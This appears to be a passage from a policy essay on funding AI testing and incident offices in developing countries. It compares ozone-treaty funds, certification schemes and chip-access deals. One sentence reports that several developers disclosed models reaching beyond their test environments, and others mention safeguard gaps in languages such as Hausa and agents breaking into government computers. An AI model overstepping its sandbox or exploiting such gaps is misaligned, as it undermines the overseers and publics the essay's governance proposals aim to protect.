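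The cost of running an office and its tests is much easier to define. The three-language test in the budget for a small office would cost $14,700, or $4,900 per language, and a fund could reimburse that at a fixed rate, as the Multilateral Fund does for countries that use little refrigerant. The new fund would also avoid the Multilateral Fund's largest expense, which is paying companies to convert factories, because AI developers such as OpenAI and Google would not need such payments.

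Compensation becomes difficult to price when a government acts on its test results. Suppose Tavoria turns down a free medical chatbot because it gives dangerous advice in the national language. Nurses lose a service that might have helped them in other ways, and there is no formula for how much a donor should pay to make up for that loss.

A trade ban like the ozone treaty's would work even less well, because it needs most suppliers to be inside the agreement. If the United States and China stayed out, poorer states that refused AI from non-members would lose access to nearly all the leading models.

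The strongest reply is that large markets can set conditions for companies directly. French President Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles before they can enter markets, allAfrica reported. The EU, with about 450 million people, already does something similar through its AI law. A smaller country could choose to buy only models that meet the EU's rules, which would cost the developers almost nothing.

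Companies sometimes withhold products from a market, even one as large as the EU. In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer the EU its next models that handled both images and text, because it found the EU's rules too unpredictable. European customers had other suppliers, but a country with a few thousand subscribers could lose a service for years before the company reconsidered.

Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a frontier model in an emergency, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said it should be a condition of the sale. This is realistic for a government's own systems, because it means little more than a right to cancel and a tested way to disconnect. It would not affect citizens' own use of the model or AI agents abroad.

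### Measurement and the donors' interest

Outsiders can test a public AI model by putting questions to it, much as scientists on the island of Jeju sampled the wind carrying China's CFC-11 without needing China's permission. But they can't test a model that a company has not released, or see a private conversation in which someone asks for help with a crime. Military systems are even harder to examine. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left out defence rules because governments often don't publish them, so a researcher can't tell whether a rule is secret or doesn't exist.

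Victims can report some of what tests miss, if they have somebody to tell. Before the Bridgetown summit, Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. That is about one team for every four low-income countries. Paying for more teams would be a sensible use of capacity money, because they would also handle ordinary cyberattacks and so be useful from the first day.

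Donors had a direct interest in paying for ozone work, because a tonne of CFCs does about the same damage to the ozone layer whichever country releases it. The same is partly true of AI safety. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) treats it as a good that everyone can use without leaving less for others, but also stresses how much the few countries that develop frontier AI differ from the many that only use it. If a model developed in California helped someone build a biological weapon, an office in Tavoria probably could not have prevented it. A donor worried mainly about that danger would do better to pay for testing in California.

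The donor would still benefit. Anyone with a translation program, including people in the donor's own country, can exploit a gap in a model's safeguards in Hausa. An early report from Tavoria about an agent that breaks into government computers could warn other countries, and criminals can attack foreign targets from a country with no incident team. These benefits probably justify $56 million a year, but they are harder to show a finance minister than a fall in CFC use.

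### Thirty months in AI

Countries were expected to take 28 to 30 months on average to draft a biosafety framework. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months later. In between, it released models including GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3.

METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time. It measures the length by how long the task takes a skilled person, and most of the tasks involve software. Its estimate was about five minutes for GPT-4 and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, roughly 27 times as long. This works out at one doubling every six months:

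29 months ÷ log₂(27) ≈ 6 months

A team drafting a framework over that period would have seen almost five doublings before it finished.

The kinds of risk also change during drafting. A country that began drafting when GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and took 28 months would have finished in September 2026. Its committee would mostly have discussed chatbots that gave bad answers at first. Before it finished, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, as Mascellino reported. The UN's scientific panel warned in June 2026 that AI was "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

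International funds are slow too. Governments added HFCs to the ozone treaty in 2016, but the Multilateral Fund's committee took until December 2024 to agree how much it would pay per kilogram to replace them.

However, some of an office's work would not go out of date so quickly. A purchasing rule that requires a local test before the government signs a contract need not mention any particular model. Native speakers can rate a new system's answers as easily as an old one's, although they will need new questions. The ozone treaty's method is also worth copying, because its members can tighten existing cuts without every parliament having to ratify them again. The numbers are therefore a strong reason not to spend the first grant on a comprehensive AI law, but a much weaker reason not to pay people to test systems every year.

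### Keeping testers and getting into the models

Far more private employers want people who can test AI than people who can fill in ozone reports. Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised technical posts at up to £145,000 (about $190,000), nearly five times the $40,000 salary budgeted for a tester in the small office. A good tester in Nairobi may be able to work for a foreign company without moving.

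Richer governments also lose staff. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025, after the change of president, and joined Anthropic soon after.

A poorer state could recruit from universities and let testers keep part-time academic posts, or pay for a degree in return for several years of service. These arrangements would slow the loss of staff but not end it. The money spent on a tester who leaves is not always wasted, because they may go on to run better checks at a local bank, for example. But an office with two testers loses half its experience when one resigns, so regional centres would be less vulnerable to departures.

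Funding cannot secure access to a model if its developer refuses to provide it. The signatories of the September call want companies to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess risks, but these evaluators work mostly in countries that already have large institutes. In *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (2026), Danish, a researcher at the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked the panel to study how access to frontier models is changing. A fund could make access a condition of its own contracts. For example, it could pay for public services to use a model only if the developer lets a regional centre test it before release. This condition would influence developers only if the contracts were large.

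### Rival donors and imported rules

The United States and China both offer AI to poorer states, and each has a commercial and political interest in which offer those states accept. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to export complete American packages of chips, models and applications. Three days later China proposed its World AI Cooperation Organization. A government that built its public services on one country's systems might hesitate to let the other country's experts test them.

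The ozone fund avoided much of this by putting rich and developing countries on one committee, with one set of rules. No AI programme has an equivalent. But rivalry gives poorer states some bargaining power. A government could ask both suppliers to accept the same local tests before choosing between them.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that countries between the two leading AI powers build frontier AI together before they become more dependent on those powers. It cites the CERN physics laboratory and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. The project might give its members more influence, but most of the poorest states could not afford a share and would probably gain only a third supplier of AI.

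Researchers and campaigners in developing countries disagree about what outside help should be for. Danish argues that scattered, overlapping talks on AI have sometimes sidelined developing countries' priorities, and puts more weight on who profits from these countries' data, on technology transfer and on respect for their own policy choices. Two civil society coalitions took a similar position before the UN's July dialogue and asked for a Global South-led approach to AI, according to the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026).

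Samuel Segun, Rachel Adams and colleagues, most of them at African institutions, share the complaint that Africans have had little influence on the safety debate. But in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), they call for more safety work in Africa, including an African AI safety institute and tests in at least 25 African languages. Encode Justice (2025), a youth-led campaign group, urges rich countries to help set up such institutes through partnerships and locally adapted plans.

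The American-funded advice on biosafety laws gives the sceptics some support. A donor could promote its own preferences in AI too, for example by funding a law copied from the EU's in a country with nobody to enforce it. Participants at the February meeting in New York feared that the growing patchwork of national and regional rules could lock developing countries into particular regulatory systems.

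The objection is much weaker when the money pays for tests that local people write. Kanni Wignaraja, the UN Development Programme's regional director for Asia and the Pacific, said that Pacific countries had made real gains from AI, but "within a system the Pacific did not design" (Karim, 2026, *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens*). An office that writes its own test questions in Samoan or Tongan would at least set the standard that a foreign system has to meet in that office's country.

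### A treaty fund

Several researchers have proposed ways to create the missing conditions. In 2024 Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a framework convention on AI. Governments would agree on general principles and then negotiate separate protocols, including one on safety. The ozone agreements developed in much the same way, with a general convention in 1985 and a protocol limiting ozone-depleting chemicals in 1987.

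The UN advisory body's proposed global fund would provide money without imposing treaty duties. Wendy Hall, a member of that body, warned that without a fund "we risk going down the same route as we did with climate change", according to the Inquirer's *UN wants global AI fund to help developing nations adapt to tech*. A Montreal-style fund would combine money with treaty duties. Each government would accept a duty, such as running an incident office and testing public AI systems every year. Rich members would owe fixed contributions, and a committee split equally between donors and recipients would agree on the costs.

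If all UN members shared $56 million a year according to the UN's scale of assessments, the United States would pay about $12 million and China about $11 million. These amounts are small for both governments, but China receives money as a developing country under the ozone treaty and might resist becoming a donor. The United States has been openly wary of a larger UN role in AI. Until governments agree on the duty, the committee would have no basis for deciding which costs to pay.

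*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews many such proposals and adds a more demanding one. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of every model above a set amount of computing power, and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. This would address the most advanced models directly, but it depends on the leading countries letting foreigners order their companies to pause. Poorer states would have little part in it unless their institutes joined the network.

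### Certifying countries

In 2023 Robert Trager and eleven colleagues proposed that an international body should certify governments instead of companies. Their report, *International governance of civilian AI*, draws partly on aviation, where a UN agency audits how well each government oversees its airlines. The AI body would set minimum standards and check whether each country's regulator applied them. Members would then refuse imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries chips and other inputs for AI.

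This would create both a duty and a penalty, and it would give capacity funding a clear goal, because Tavoria could ask for help to pass the audit. It could also seriously harm Tavoria, whose exporters might lose customers because an office of five people failed an inspection, even though the country had no dangerous AI of its own. The ozone treaty reduced the same problem by giving poorer countries grants and ten extra years to comply, and an AI scheme would need something similar.

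Enforcement would also be difficult. Customs officers can test a cylinder for CFCs, but they cannot tell by looking at a shirt whether its designer used AI. Inspectors might also certify a government for its laws and committees without checking whether anyone used them. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) identifies useful lessons for AI in transport and trade agreements, but concludes that governments cannot simply copy existing institutions.

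### Chips or models in return for oversight

Haydn Belfield, a British researcher, has proposed a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections and may receive help with civilian nuclear power. Belfield's agreement would let countries import advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified their rules for frontier AI.

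The United States briefly planned something like this by itself. In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule limiting most countries to about 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027. A country could double its limit by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply, and said it would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status".

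Any similar scheme would probably draw the same complaint. A country might buy Chinese chips instead, or download a model that someone else had trained. The poorest states import so few advanced chips that the threat of losing them would hardly matter.

Access to AI models is a more relevant offer to poorer states than funding for safety capacity. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* says countries with leading AI companies might share the benefits of AI to gain cooperation on governance and to serve their own geopolitical interests. For example, a donor could pay for a country's clinics and schools to use a good model, and in return the government would test it every year, publish the results and report incidents.

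Tavoria could meet those terms with the small office it might want anyway. But the developer, if it supplied the free access itself, could end the arrangement after a bad test result, and the government would know that when deciding what to publish. An independent fund should therefore hold the money and let the country change suppliers.
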